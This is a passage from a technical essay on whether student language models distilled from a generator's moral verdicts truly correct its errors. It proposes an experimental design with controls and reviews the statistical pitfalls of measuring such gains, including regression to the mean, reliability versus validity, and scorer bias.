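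Both choices reduce noise. The probabilities of a one-word answer give the same information as a very large number of sampled answers, so the label has no sampling error. Drawing principles at random works like drawing wordings at random, because the quirks of any one principle average out over many comparisons. Suppose three principles lead the model to prefer the first reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, and if the second reply is better, the scoring model learns a mistake that no single principle caused. Averaging does not reduce a leaning that appears under all 16 principles.

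When the labelling model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities became extreme, and the researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. This limit makes the labels less confident without changing which reply they favour, so it doesn't correct any wrong majority verdicts. The researchers evaluated the finished assistant mainly by asking people which model's replies they preferred. These comparisons can show that the assistant improved, but not that its judgment surpassed the labelling model's majority verdict. As Burns and colleagues point out, constitutional AI also began with a model that had already learned from human preferences, which is another possible source of good judgment.

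The weak-to-strong study did use a baseline without sampling noise, and it included moral questions. Four of its 22 language tasks came from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments. In one, the model decides whether an excuse for not doing something is valid, and in another, whether a description of somebody's character fits what they did. Burns and colleagues report medians over all the tasks and, for confidentiality, replaced the dataset names in their plots with shuffled numbers, so readers can't tell whether the students corrected their supervisors on the four moral tasks.

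De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tracked a shared error, siding with the narrator, which barely changed as their model became less sensitive to the order of the options. This is what we would expect from noise reduction without correction, although a change in order sensitivity can also be a change in systematic error.

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) ran the study closest to ordinary moral distillation, *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*. They tested 12 open models, from 3 billion to 123 billion parameters, on four sets of moral questions with two possible answers. Before any training, they compared prompts and found that models were more accurate when the prompt laid out a moral framework. Models did best when asked to reason from first principles or to combine a psychological theory of basic human values with an ethics of care.

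Chakraborty and colleagues then chose a high-performing generator, had it write out its reasoning and verdict on each case under this kind of prompt, and fine-tuned smaller models on the filtered results. One part of the loss trains the student to reproduce the generator's text, and an added term trains it to match the meaning of the generator's reasoning, even in different words. They report that moral competence passed from the large models to the small ones, which could then use it without extra computation.

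They claim that small models can acquire a large model's competence, which a student can do without surpassing its generator. The measures they name are accuracy and F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Both measure agreement with the dataset's labels, so they can't show whether a student's gain came from steadier verdicts or better ones.

A generator judges better under a well-designed moral prompt than under a plain one, and a student trained on the better answers can learn to give them without the prompt. If the student then outscores the plainly prompted generator, it may have learned only to reproduce judgments the generator already makes under the better prompt. A fair test compares the student with the generator's majority verdict under the prompt that produced the labels.

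The added term may also discourage the student from correcting the generator's errors. Suppose the generator overlooks the organiser's permission and reasons that a volunteer stole the unsold cakes because they belonged to the school. If the student took the permission into account and cleared her, the loss would penalise both its verdict and its reasons for differing from the generator's.

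## An experiment that tells the two apart

Each published study of moral distillation leaves out at least one of the comparisons that would show why a student outscored its generator. A developer who controls the training can make all of them. The experiment requires a few hundred cases that the generator reliably gets wrong, repeated answers from every model, and a few dozen training runs.

### Sorting the held-out cases

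The developer needs cases held out of training, each with a reference verdict whose source is on record. They should be of the same kinds as the training cases, because a student corrects errors by learning from similar cases, but not just training cases with the names changed. Wilson and colleagues checked for such overlap in their mathematics experiment. Of the 134 hardest test problems, one appeared word for word in the training pool and two others closely resembled problems in it. Leaving out all three changed the share of corrected majorities by less than its margin of error.

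The generator answers every held-out case 40 times, in the wording that produced the training labels. The developer uses the first 20 answers only to sort the cases:

- Right-majority: at least 14 of the 20 match the reference.
- Divided: between 7 and 13 match.
- Wrong-majority: at most 6 match.

The other 20 answers give the generator's score. If we used the same answers to group the cases and to score the generator, cases where the generator was unlucky would land in the wrong-majority group and then seem to improve on a new set of answers (regression to the mean).

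Because the middle group is wide, few cases are wrongly placed in the other two. A case where a single answer is right 60% of the time lands in the wrong-majority group in fewer than 1 in 150 sorts, while a simple majority of five answers would put it there 32% of the time. But the sort also misses some true wrong majorities. A case with a 30% chance of a right answer ends up in the divided group about 39% of the time.

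Changes in the divided group are weak evidence, since a slight shift in training can tip those verdicts either way. A model's majority answer can also be unreliable on such cases. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) had a small Qwen model attempt 29,434 problems eight times each. On 9,218 of them, the most common answer got at most 75% of the attempts. In 28% of these no answer reached half, and in the rest the most common answer was right 69% of the time, compared with 87% over the full set.

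Before any student answers the wrong-majority cases, the developer also has to split them into isolated and shared errors by writing several similar cases for each one and putting those to the generator too. The similar cases need more than trivial edits. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 37.9% of their dilemmas kept the same verdict through trivial edits but changed it when the story was told from another point of view, so the developer would miss a bias towards the narrator if every variant had the same narrator.

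### Six scores to compare

Each model answers each held-out case 20 times in the labelling wording and 20 times across balanced wordings, all at the same temperature. The developer records the accuracy of single answers and of majority verdicts.

| Model | Explanation of a student's gain that it tests |
|---|---|
| Generator, one answer | None; this is the usual baseline |
| Generator, majority of 20 answers in the labelling wording | The student only averages away noise |
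| Generator, majority of 20 answers over balanced wordings | The student only averages away effects of wording |
| Student before fine-tuning | The student already judged these cases correctly |
| Student fine-tuned on one generator answer per case | None; this is the student most developers would build |
| Student fine-tuned on the generator's majority verdicts | The student learned from the generator's occasional right answers |

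For the balanced vote, the developer collects five answers to each of four versions of the question ("approve" or "oppose", with "yes" or "no" printed first) and records which course of action each answer favours. If this vote is right on 30 of the 200 cases where the original majority was wrong, a student that corrects only those 30 has only averaged out effects of wording.

The two fine-tuned students differ only in their labels, which are single answers from the generator for one and majority votes for the other. Voting removes most of the noise from the labels, but it also removes any sign that the generator's answers were nearly evenly split. For example, in ten similar cases the reference might clear everyone, while the generator clears two of the people 95% of the time and the other eight 45% of the time. On average, 55% of the single-answer labels clear the person, so a student that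 treats the ten cases alike learns to clear all ten. The voted labels clear only two of the ten, so the same student learns to blame everyone. If a student trained on single answers corrects cases that a student trained on votes does not, the corrections likely come from the generator's minority answers.

Gkountouras and colleagues saw a related loss when they trained only on problems where the most common answer had at least half the votes. Average accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.1%, and they concluded that even a weak majority carries useful information. So cases that divide the generator should stay in the training data, but the developer scores the divided held-out cases separately.

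### What the student could already do

A student that corrects its generator may be using judgment it had before it saw a single label. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this by repeating the weak-to-strong experiment of Burns and colleagues with open models. They used four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students of 7 to 9 billion, and 15 language tasks, one of them from the ETHICS benchmark. Over the 180 training runs the average accuracies were:

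| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before fine-tuning | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

Here the students beat their supervisors by 3.3 points, and as in the original experiment, none of that lead comes from sampling noise. To find where it comes from, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor answered correctly and whether the student trained on correct labels did.

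| Supervisor | Student trained on correct labels | Accuracy of the student trained on the supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | about 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | about 12% |

The student corrected most of its supervisor's mistakes on questions that it could have learned to answer from correct labels. It corrected about 12% of the mistakes on other questions, which is hardly more than chance, because fine-tuning a model on a different random half of the data changed 10% to 11% of its predictions. The third row shows that the student also learned from its supervisor, whose labels led it to some right answers that correct labels on other questions had not produced. Goel and colleagues call this complementary knowledge.

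They attribute the 71.9% to elicitation, meaning that fine-tuning brought out abilities the student had from pretraining. Smoothing would produce the same result, though. A student that pools similar questions can override an isolated wrong label, and a copy trained on correct labels would get that question right too. The student's verdicts before fine-tuning help narrow this down. Suppose a fine-tuned student is right on 60 of 100 wrong-majority cases. If it was already right on 45 of those 60 before fine-tuning, its generator's labels can have taught it at most the other 15.

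Even the 15 are uncertain, since fine-tuning may only have made concepts from pretraining more prominent. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) takes up this hypothesis. The developer can test it by training another copy on the same labels with the whole class removed, such as every case about volunteers. If this copy also clears the volunteer with the cakes, the labels on similar cases were not the source.

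To get verdicts from the untrained student, Goel and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of the model. A chat model can answer directly, but a model fresh from pretraining needs worked examples in its prompt. These should be clear cases from outside the classes under test.

The untrained student also shows in advance how much room there is for a gain of this kind. Goel and colleagues build on a measure called error consistency,

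k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two models agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong, and chance agreement is what their accuracies alone would produce. Say that a generator's majority verdict is right on 80 of 100 cases and the untrained student's on 75. By chance they would agree on 60 + 5 = 65. If they agree on 85, k is 0.57, and it follows that both are wrong on 15 cases and the student is right on only five of the generator's 20 errors. Had their errors been unrelated, the student would have been right on 15 of the 20.

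Goel and colleagues used a version that also accounts for the models' probabilities, and found that the more a supervisor and an untrained student resembled each other on a task, the less the student gained from training. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. Across 130 language models, they also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A moral student with the same kind of pretraining as its generator is therefore likely to share its errors.

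They left out three weaker supervisors because training on their labels had made the students worse on some tasks. That is defensible in a study of where gains come from, but a developer who claims that distillation improves moral judgment has to report such runs.

### Planted errors and corrected labels

The experiment needs testing, because a failure to find corrections might only mean that it was too small. For the first control, the developer takes 5,000 training cases with undisputed labels and makes two altered copies. In one, they change 500 labels from "nothing wrong" to "wrong" on randomly chosen cases. In the other, they make the same change to 500 cases where a landlord treated a tenant properly. Both copies have a 10% error rate and lean equally towards blame, so any difference between the students trained on them must come from how concentrated the errors are.

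On held-out cases, the student trained on scattered errors should clear the landlords and nearly everyone else who is blameless, while the student trained on concentrated errors should blame the landlords. If the first student also makes scattered errors on held-out cases, the training set is too small or the training too long for smoothing to work. If neither student blames the landlords, pretraining has overridden the labels, and students might not learn the generator's own shared errors either.

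Scattered planted errors represent isolated errors, because each wrong label stays wrong however often the student sees it. To imitate noise, the developer would need several labels per case and would decide separately whether to flip each one. In the theory of Das and Sanghavi, a student outperforms its generator only when the rate of random errors falls in a middle range, so a second rate, such as 30%, is worth trying if the first has no effect.

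The developer should compare these students on the cases where their labels conflict. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an experiment that trained copies of one model to state their confidence in an answer. One copy learned from how often the original model gave that answer, and another from a score computed from the model's internal states. The difference between the copies came from the minority of questions where their training targets disagreed. On 13.4% of questions, answer frequency understated accuracy by 0.38, and the copy trained on frequency inherited the error. The experiment used confidence scores rather than verdicts, but averaging over all cases would likewise hide a planted error that affects a tenth of them.

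The other control gives a student a real correction to learn. The developer picks a class on which the generator makes a shared error, replaces some of its labels with reference verdicts, and trains another student. If that student's majority verdicts on the class do not improve, the experiment cannot detect a correction, so failing to find one in the ordinary student is not evidence that none occurred.

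Replacing a few labels may not be enough. If the generator's single answers are right 10% of the time throughout the class, and the developer corrects a share c of the labels, the share of right labels is

c + 0.1(1 − c)

which passes one half at c = 0.44. A student that treats the whole class alike would not change one majority verdict if the developer corrected a quarter of the labels. Corrections of a quarter, a half and all of them make a sensible series, and the last also shows the most that this student can learn from verdicts on such cases. Li and Cai prove that beating the supervision it trained on does not imply that a student matches one trained on correct labels, or the reverse.

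### Three students with the same score

The following numbers are invented. There are 1,000 held-out cases. On divided cases, every model is right half the time. On the rest, single answers depart from the model's own modal verdict 10% of the time for the generator, 2% for the steadier student, 5% for the smoothing student, and 10% for the correcting student. The table shows the number of cases on which each model's majority verdict is right, and its last row shows the average number of right single answers.

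| Held-out cases | Generator | Steadier student | Smoothing student | Correcting student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 right-majority | 650 | 650 | 625 | 635 |
| 150 divided | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 wrong-majority, isolated errors | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 100 wrong-majority, shared errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| All 1,000, majority verdicts | 725 | 725 | 740 | 770 |
| All 1,000, single answers | 680 | 716 | 716 | 716 |

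All three students beat their generator by 3.6 points on single answers, and a developer who reported only that would describe them identically.

The steadier student has corrected no errors. The smoothing student corrects 40 isolated errors but overturns 25 sound verdicts, probably on exceptions like the volunteer who took the raffle money. Its net gain is small and would disappear if the generator's vote over balanced wordings scored 745. The correcting student is as noisy as the generator and has lost 15 sound verdicts, perhaps because it now rules against some narrators who were in the right. But it has changed its verdict on most of a class of cases that the generator gets wrong no matter how often it is asked.

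A real table would not have exact zeros, because some verdicts change with every retraining. The rule for reading the table therefore has to allow for chance.

### The decision rule

The developer should fix the thresholds before training starts and then work through these steps in order.

1. Check the student trained on corrected labels. If it shows no correction in the class that the developer corrected, stop, because the experiment is too weak to support any conclusion about the others.
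2. Compare the student's majority verdicts with both of the generator's votes. A student that beats only single answers has reduced noise. One that beats the vote in the labelling wording but not the balanced vote has averaged out effects of wording.
3. Look at the wrong-majority cases. The student must put right more of them than retraining does by chance, and the gains must outnumber the sound verdicts it has lost.
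4. See where the corrections fall. If they cover most of a class on which the generator was wrong throughout, the student has corrected a shared error. If they are scattered among cases whose neighbours the generator judged correctly, it has smoothed isolated ones.
5. Set aside the cases that the student judged correctly before fine-tuning, and those that the copy trained without the class also gets right. Only the remaining corrections are good evidence that the generator's labels improved the student's judgment.

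The steadier student fails step 2. The smoothing student passes it narrowly, and a developer would have to decide at step 3 whether 40 gains against 25 losses is more than luck. The correcting student reaches step 5, where the outcome depends on what it could do before fine-tuning. Step 4 is enough to support a claim that this student is a better moral judge than its generator, whatever the outcome of step 5, but a claim that distillation made it better depends on step 5.

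### How many cases, answers and training runs

The number of wrong-majority cases limits how small an effect the experiment can detect. If retraining corrects about 10% of them by chance, as Goel and colleagues' results suggest, then 200 cases would produce about 20 chance corrections, give or take four, and a student that corrected 40 would stand out clearly. With 50 cases, chance would produce about five corrections, give or take two, and a student that corrected ten might have done so by chance.

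If a generator is wrong on a fifth of the cases, 1,000 cases will include 200 where its majority answer is wrong. A strong generator that misses 5% of clear cases needs 4,000 to produce the same number, and sorting them takes 80,000 short answers. After sorting, the developer can keep all the wrong-majority cases and a random sample of about 400 right-majority ones, then scale up the results from that sample.

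For shared errors, the number of classes matters more than the number of cases. One class of 100 cases gives one piece of evidence about whether distillation corrects shared errors, while ten classes of ten cases give closer to ten. Li and Cai show that randomly chosen reference labels can miss rare kinds of case, so the developer should collect reference verdicts class by class. Testing several students also takes more verdicts if the students differ in different places. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 reference labels were enough to tell gains from losses when the comparisons were duplicates of one another, whether there were two comparisons or 256. When the comparisons were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for two comparisons to 749 for 256. These figures depend on the size of the simulated gains.

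Each kind of student needs several training runs. Wilson and colleagues trained with two random seeds per reward, and after ten steps the advantage of training on correct answers was smaller than the spread between seeds. Five runs for each kind of student seems a reasonable minimum. If each run changed 10% of verdicts independently, three or more of the five would make the same change by chance on fewer than 1% of cases. Close cases change more easily than clear ones, so the real figure is higher, but a correction that appears in most of the runs is still far more convincing than one that appears once. The developer should report the average score of the five students, not the score of their combined vote, because voting would remove errors that individual students still make.

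The experiment takes 40 runs, five for each of the two ordinary students, the copy trained without a class, the two planted-error students and the three levels of corrected labels. If each student answers 600 cases 40 times, that comes to 960,000 short answers, fewer than Huang collected for the audit of yes-no bias.

### Without reference verdicts

Some conclusions can be drawn without a reference. If a student's majority verdict agrees with its generator's on every case, the student has corrected none of the generator's systematic errors, and any gain in the accuracy of its single answers comes from noise reduction. If the two differ on 30 yes-or-no cases out of 1,000, the accuracy of the student's majority verdicts is within three percentage points of the generator's.

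The planted-error control also works when nobody knows which landlords were at fault. The developer can train one student on the generator's original labels and another on the same labels with a bias against landlords added, then count how many landlord verdicts differ on held-out cases. This measures how readily a shared bias passes into a student. The developer can also measure noise and contradictions between the halves of a flip pair without knowing who was at fault.

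The developer cannot show that the changed verdicts are better. Asking another language model to judge them is risky, because judges favour models that make the same mistakes they do. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of others to 8,707 hard exam questions without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A judge that resembles the generator would probably favour a student that had copied the generator's errors over one that had corrected them.

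Polling several generators is no substitute either. Li and Cai point out that disagreements among supervisors show only how their errors differ, so an error they all share goes undetected.

An imperfect panel can still show whether a change is an improvement if the developer can defend a limit on how often the panel is wrong. Suppose a student and its generator's vote differ on 100 cases, and the panel sides with the student on 70 and with the generator on 30. If the panel is wrong on at most 15 of the 100, the student is ahead by at least 55 to 45. If it could be wrong on 20, the two might be tied. Li and Cai work out the corresponding range for squared error. If that range excludes zero, the sign of the gain is certain. The limit has to come from outside the experiment, for example from the panel's error rate on undisputed cases.

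## Statistics for the comparison and how they mislead

A developer who runs this experiment gets only a limited number of answers per case, so they must estimate the true chance that the generator blames the man with the tea. The obvious ways of estimating it err in predictable directions. Some overstate systematic error, and one makes an unchanged model appear to have corrected itself.

### Noise and bias from repeated answers

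Estimating noise takes no reference verdicts. If a single answer to a yes-or-no case is right with probability q, two answers from separate sessions differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the noise term in the error equation. Over a set of cases, therefore,

noise² = ½ × share of cases on which two independent answers differ

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, works out what such pairs show when the developer does have a reference. Both answers are wrong with probability (1 − q)², which is the squared bias, so

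bias² = share of cases on which both answers are wrong

In the 100 invented cases used earlier to illustrate voting, two answers differ on 22.8 cases on average and are both wrong on 21.1. Halving the 22.8 gives the 11.4 errors of noise found before. With K answers to a case, w of them wrong, averaging over all pairs gives

noise² = w(K − w) / K(K − 1)  and  bias² = w(w − 1) / K(K − 1)

and the two add up to w/K, the share of wrong answers.

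Squaring the observed error rate, (w/K)², overestimates the squared bias by q(1 − q)/K on average, because the observed rate varies by chance and the expected value of its square includes that variance. With five answers for each of the 100 cases, the estimate would average 23.4 errors of bias instead of 21.1. If the developer asked the generator five times per case and the student 20 times, the average estimate would fall from 23.4 to 21.7 even if the two models were identical.

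*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) removes the excess by estimating the total error and subtracting an estimate of the variance. It also warns against averaging the bias over cases before squaring it, because opposite errors then cancel. A generator that is too harsh on landlords and equally too lenient on tenants would appear to have no bias. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found no unbiased estimator for logarithmic error, which is the main version used for error-incoherence. With few repetitions, the paper's estimates overstated the bias and understated the variance.

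### Extrapolating the vote

A student beats its generator's majority verdict only if it beats a vote over unlimited answers, which nobody can collect. *Best-of-∞* (2025) approximates that vote by sampling each case until the majority is settled at a chosen level of confidence, so most of the samples go to close cases.

Extrapolating from a few answers per case is cheaper but much less reliable. Liu's bounds imply that if we know only the accuracy of single answers and how often two answers differ, the accuracy of the unlimited vote can lie anywhere in the range

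accuracy of one answer ± share of cases on which two answers differ

For some values the range is narrower. For the 100 cases, it runs from 44.8 to 90.3 correct verdicts, and the true figure is 80. The same information puts a three-answer vote between 64.1 and 75.0, and the true figure is 69.6. More cases would not narrow these ranges. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026) likewise finds a limit on what can be learned from a fixed number of answers per question, even with infinitely many questions.

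To get a single forecast, we have to assume how q is spread over the cases. One of Liu's models is

q = Φ(η − γZ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Z is a case's difficulty, which follows a normal distribution. The unlimited vote then scores Φ(η/γ). When Liu tested the model on two language tasks, its forecasts for votes of three and five answers were off by about 0.2 points on average. Fitted to the 100 invented cases, however, it predicts about 71 for the unlimited vote, nine short of the truth, because those cases sit at three values of q instead of spreading smoothly. A student whose majority verdicts scored 78 would seem to have beaten the generator's vote when it had fallen two short of it.

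The upper end of the range is more useful because it sets a noise ceiling like the one in the audits of moral verdicts. In one of Liu's settings, a Qwen model at a temperature of 0.2 gave different answers on only about 0.6% of cases, so noise reduction could add at most about 0.6 points.

Comparisons between models also have to use the same vote size. On one of Liu's tasks, Phi-4-mini (temperature 2) trailed Llama 3.1 8B (temperature 0.2) by 0.86 points on single answers but led it by 1.04 points after a vote of five.

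### Variation from cases, wordings and training runs

A student's measured gain also depends on which cases, wordings and training runs the developer happened to use. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance of a score among such conditions and predicts how much a different design would reduce it. For the average gain over C cases, W wordings, S training runs (each with its own random seed) and R answers per combination, the variance is approximately

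σ²(case)/C + σ²(wording)/W + σ²(run)/S + σ²(case × wording)/CW + σ²(case × run)/CS + σ²(repeat)/CWSR

For example, the case × run term measures how much retraining changes the gain on particular cases. The invented components in the table below are 0.10 for cases, 0.0002 for wordings, 0.0004 for runs, 0.04 for case × wording, 0.05 for case × run and 0.10 for repeats. All three designs use 20,000 answers from the student.

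| Cases | Wordings | Training runs | Answers per combination | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.6 points |

Using ten times as many cases barely helps, because the variance between training runs does not shrink with the number of cases. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that use language models as judges. If judges differ in which systems they favour, only adding judges, not test items, reduces the resulting variance.

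Developers can estimate the variance components from a pilot study before choosing a design, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends. They calculate the estimates by subtraction. For instance, the observed variance between the five students' average gains includes some variation from repeats and from the case × run term, so the developer subtracts those. The result can be negative when the component is small, and *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the usual practice of setting negative estimates to zero. That study had only one score per combination of conditions, so it could not separate pure error from the interaction of all the conditions. The third design in the table has the same weakness, so a pilot needs at least two answers per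 combination.

### Steeper answers or a shifted leaning

A student can differ from its generator by holding the same leanings more decisively, or by leaning a different way. A logistic model separates the two. Let q be the chance that the generator clears the person in a case, and s the chance that the student does:

log(s / (1 − s)) = α + β log(q / (1 − q))

If β is above 1, the student's answers move further from one half in the direction the generator already favoured. For one-word verdicts, sampling at a temperature of 1/β does exactly the same thing, so this is noise reduction. If α is not zero, the student has shifted towards clearing people or towards blaming them.

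| Generator clears | Steeper student (α = 0, β = 2) | Shifted student (α = 0.8, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 20% |
| 40% | 31% | 60% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 98% |

The steeper student never changes a majority verdict. If the generator clears someone between 31% and 50% of the time, the shifted student clears them, whether or not they deserve it. Liu's model allows a similar separation for accuracy, because multiplying η and γ by the same number makes answers more decisive without changing the majority vote over unlimited samples.

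Here q and s have to count a particular verdict, such as clearing the person, rather than correct answers. A student that became more lenient would do better on the innocent and worse on the guilty, and the two changes could cancel if we counted correct answers.

A shift can also improve the overall rate of blame without improving judgment. *LUCID* (2026), which concerns models that check steps of reasoning, flipped a model's ratings at random until the share of steps rated as sound matched the true share. This closed the gap in rates but halved the F1 score on unsound steps. To check whether a student has stopped siding with narrators, the developer should therefore estimate α separately for cases where the narrator was at fault and cases where the narrator was not. If α moves towards blame in both, the student has only become harsher on narrators.

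If we fit the model using the observed share of answers as q, the sampling error in q flattens the curve. Two batches of answers from the same model would then give a β below 1, and a student that had become steadier might appear not to have changed. We can avoid this by treating each case's leaning as an unknown θ, setting the generator's log-odds to θ and the student's to α + βθ, and estimating α, β and all the θs together from the counts.

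### Regression to the mean

Suppose the generator answers each of 1,000 cases correctly 30% of the time. The developer asks it about each case five times and sets aside as hopeless the cases it never gets right. The chance of five wrong answers is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so about 168 cases are set aside. If the developer asks the generator about those cases again, a single answer is right on about 50 of them, and a vote of five new answers is right on about 27. The generator seems to have corrected itself, and a student that was an exact copy of it would seem to have corrected the generator's errors just as well.

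This is regression to the mean. Cases chosen for an extreme result include many that were extreme by luck and will usually be less extreme when sampled again. Comparing the student with a fresh batch of the generator's answers on the chosen cases removes this effect. Both then score 30%, and the gain is zero. Cases where the generator first looked perfect also need a fresh batch, because without one an unchanged model will seem to get worse on them.

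*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found this pattern when comparing successive versions of Llama and Qwen models, with ten answers to each of 2,000 exam questions. Among 454 questions that Llama 3 mostly got wrong, Llama 3.1 reliably improved on 163 and got worse on none. Among 187 that Llama 3 mostly got right, Llama 3.1 got worse on 105 and improved on none. Cacioli attributes part of this to regression to the mean. The study also dropped questions on which both versions scored 0% or both scored 100%, which probably adds to the pattern, because a question that Llama 3 always missed could stay in only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once.

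Cacioli's test for reliable change divides the change in a question's accuracy by a measurement error averaged over all questions. For the Llama pair, any change of 20 points or more counted as reliable. But if a model answers a question correctly half the time, two batches of ten answers from the same model will differ by at least 20 points about half the time. So the test overstates the number of real changes, although it still flagged more changes than it did when Cacioli shuffled the version labels. For comparing a student with its generator, an exact test on each case's counts would be safer.

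A generator that gives 20 wrong answers in a row may still sometimes give the right one. If the chance of a right answer is q, the chance of n wrong answers in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on q of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Answers, all wrong | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible rate of right answers | 45% | 26% | 14% | 7% | 3% |

If the generator misses a case 20 times out of 20, its true rate of right answers on that case could still be as high as about 14%, the 95% upper confidence limit. A student's right answer on that case may therefore be one that the generator would have given once in seven tries. The limit applies to a case chosen in advance. Among 1,000 cases with a true rate of 14%, about 49 would show 20 wrong answers by chance, so a developer who searched for cases the generator always misses would also find cases it sometimes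 gets right.

Studies that ask a model to reconsider its answer are open to the same error. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) computed a recovery rate only on responses that had failed the first time. The paper notes that its design cannot isolate the effect of the follow-up prompt, and some of those responses would presumably have passed if the model had simply answered again. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) instead counts changes both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, across all answers.

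Better formatting can also look like correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits self-correction gains into a part due to content and parts due to format, and finds that format accounts for most of the apparent effect in models of up to about 12 billion parameters. A student that always ends with a clear verdict will likewise outscore a generator that sometimes gives none, so the developer should report how many of each model's answers lacked a verdict.

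### Reliability is not validity

When there are no reference verdicts, a developer may use reliability instead, which is how consistent a measurement's results are. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why reliability is weak evidence that a model is right.

Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that it might or might not contain. Because he had built the answers himself, he knew which claims were present. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided for each claim whether the answer contained it, and its verdicts were usable for 180 answers. Zhu computed the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. For K items whose average correlation with one another is r, it is approximately

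Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

KR-20 was 0.522 on the model's verdicts and 0.523 on the error-free ones, so the 0.52 reflects a property of the test rather than the model's reliability. In simulations with the model's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

Consistent mistakes can raise the coefficient. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the model's error rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The model's real errors clustered within questions and answers, which raised KR-20 to 0.522. The model also accepted 10.4% of absent claims but rejected only 0.1% of present ones, and KR-20 did not reveal this bias.

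Repeated moral verdicts behave the same way. One natural measure of their reliability is the correlation between the correctness of two answers to the same case, which Liu writes as

ρ = (ν − μ²) / μ(1 − μ)

where μ is the accuracy of single answers and ν is the share of cases on which both answers are right. For the generator in the 100 cases, ρ is 0.48. On the 30 close cases alone it is 0, and on the other 70 it is 0.71, although the generator is the same throughout. A student that always gave the generator's modal verdict would have a ρ of 1 and still be wrong on 20 cases. Cacioli's models show how far apart the two properties can be, since Qwen 3's scores had a reliability of 0.996 and the model was right 47.7% of the time.

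Zhu recommends also computing any such coefficient on the reference verdicts, to see what a perfect scorer would get on the same test. Without reference verdicts, agreement across repeated answers measures only sampling noise, and agreement across wordings measures only sensitivity to wording.

### Errors in the scoring model

The estimates so far assume that the developer reads each verdict correctly. When answers are free text, another language model often scores them, and its own noise and bias affect every comparison.

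Setting the scoring model's temperature to zero does not remove its noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare fixed pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that gave different verdicts on an item, averaged over items. It ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. The verdicts on most items never changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts varied on only 12.5% of the items in one benchmark, but on those items two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The cloud service may have returned stored verdicts for some repeated requests, so the true rates could be higher.

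If two scorings of the same text disagree nearly 10% of the time, about 5% of verdicts differ from the scorer's usual one. If these differences are equally common for right and wrong answers, a true gain of ten points would be measured as about nine. The noise estimate is distorted more, because a generator whose judgments never changed would appear to contradict itself on nearly 10% of cases. Scoring the same text twice shows how much of the disagreement comes from the scorer.

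To measure bias, a developer has to separate it from this noise. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent scoring models each original prompt twice and then an altered version, for example with the two answers swapped or a fake citation added. They define

excess = share of verdicts that an irrelevant change alters − share that plain repetition alters

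If swapping the answers changes 9% of verdicts and repetition changes 6%, only the excess of three points counts as bias. The same subtraction works on flip pairs. One study tests whether an excess could be chance by shuffling which of an item's verdicts counts as the repetition. It reports bias only if the whole 95% interval lies above five points, and it checks other thresholds because the choice is a judgment. The study focuses on eight scoring models that return probabilities for fixed options instead of text. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, and an emotional rewrite of the better answer cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

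Noise in a text can bias its score. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, slang and missing punctuation to 3,822 responses and asked four models whether each response sided with one of two people or with neither. The models' answers changed from "neither" to one of the people up to 120 times as often as the reverse. The effect was much weaker in the more robust models, and the researchers did not verify that every altered response kept its meaning. But a student whose text is noisier than its generator's could get a different score for the same judgment.

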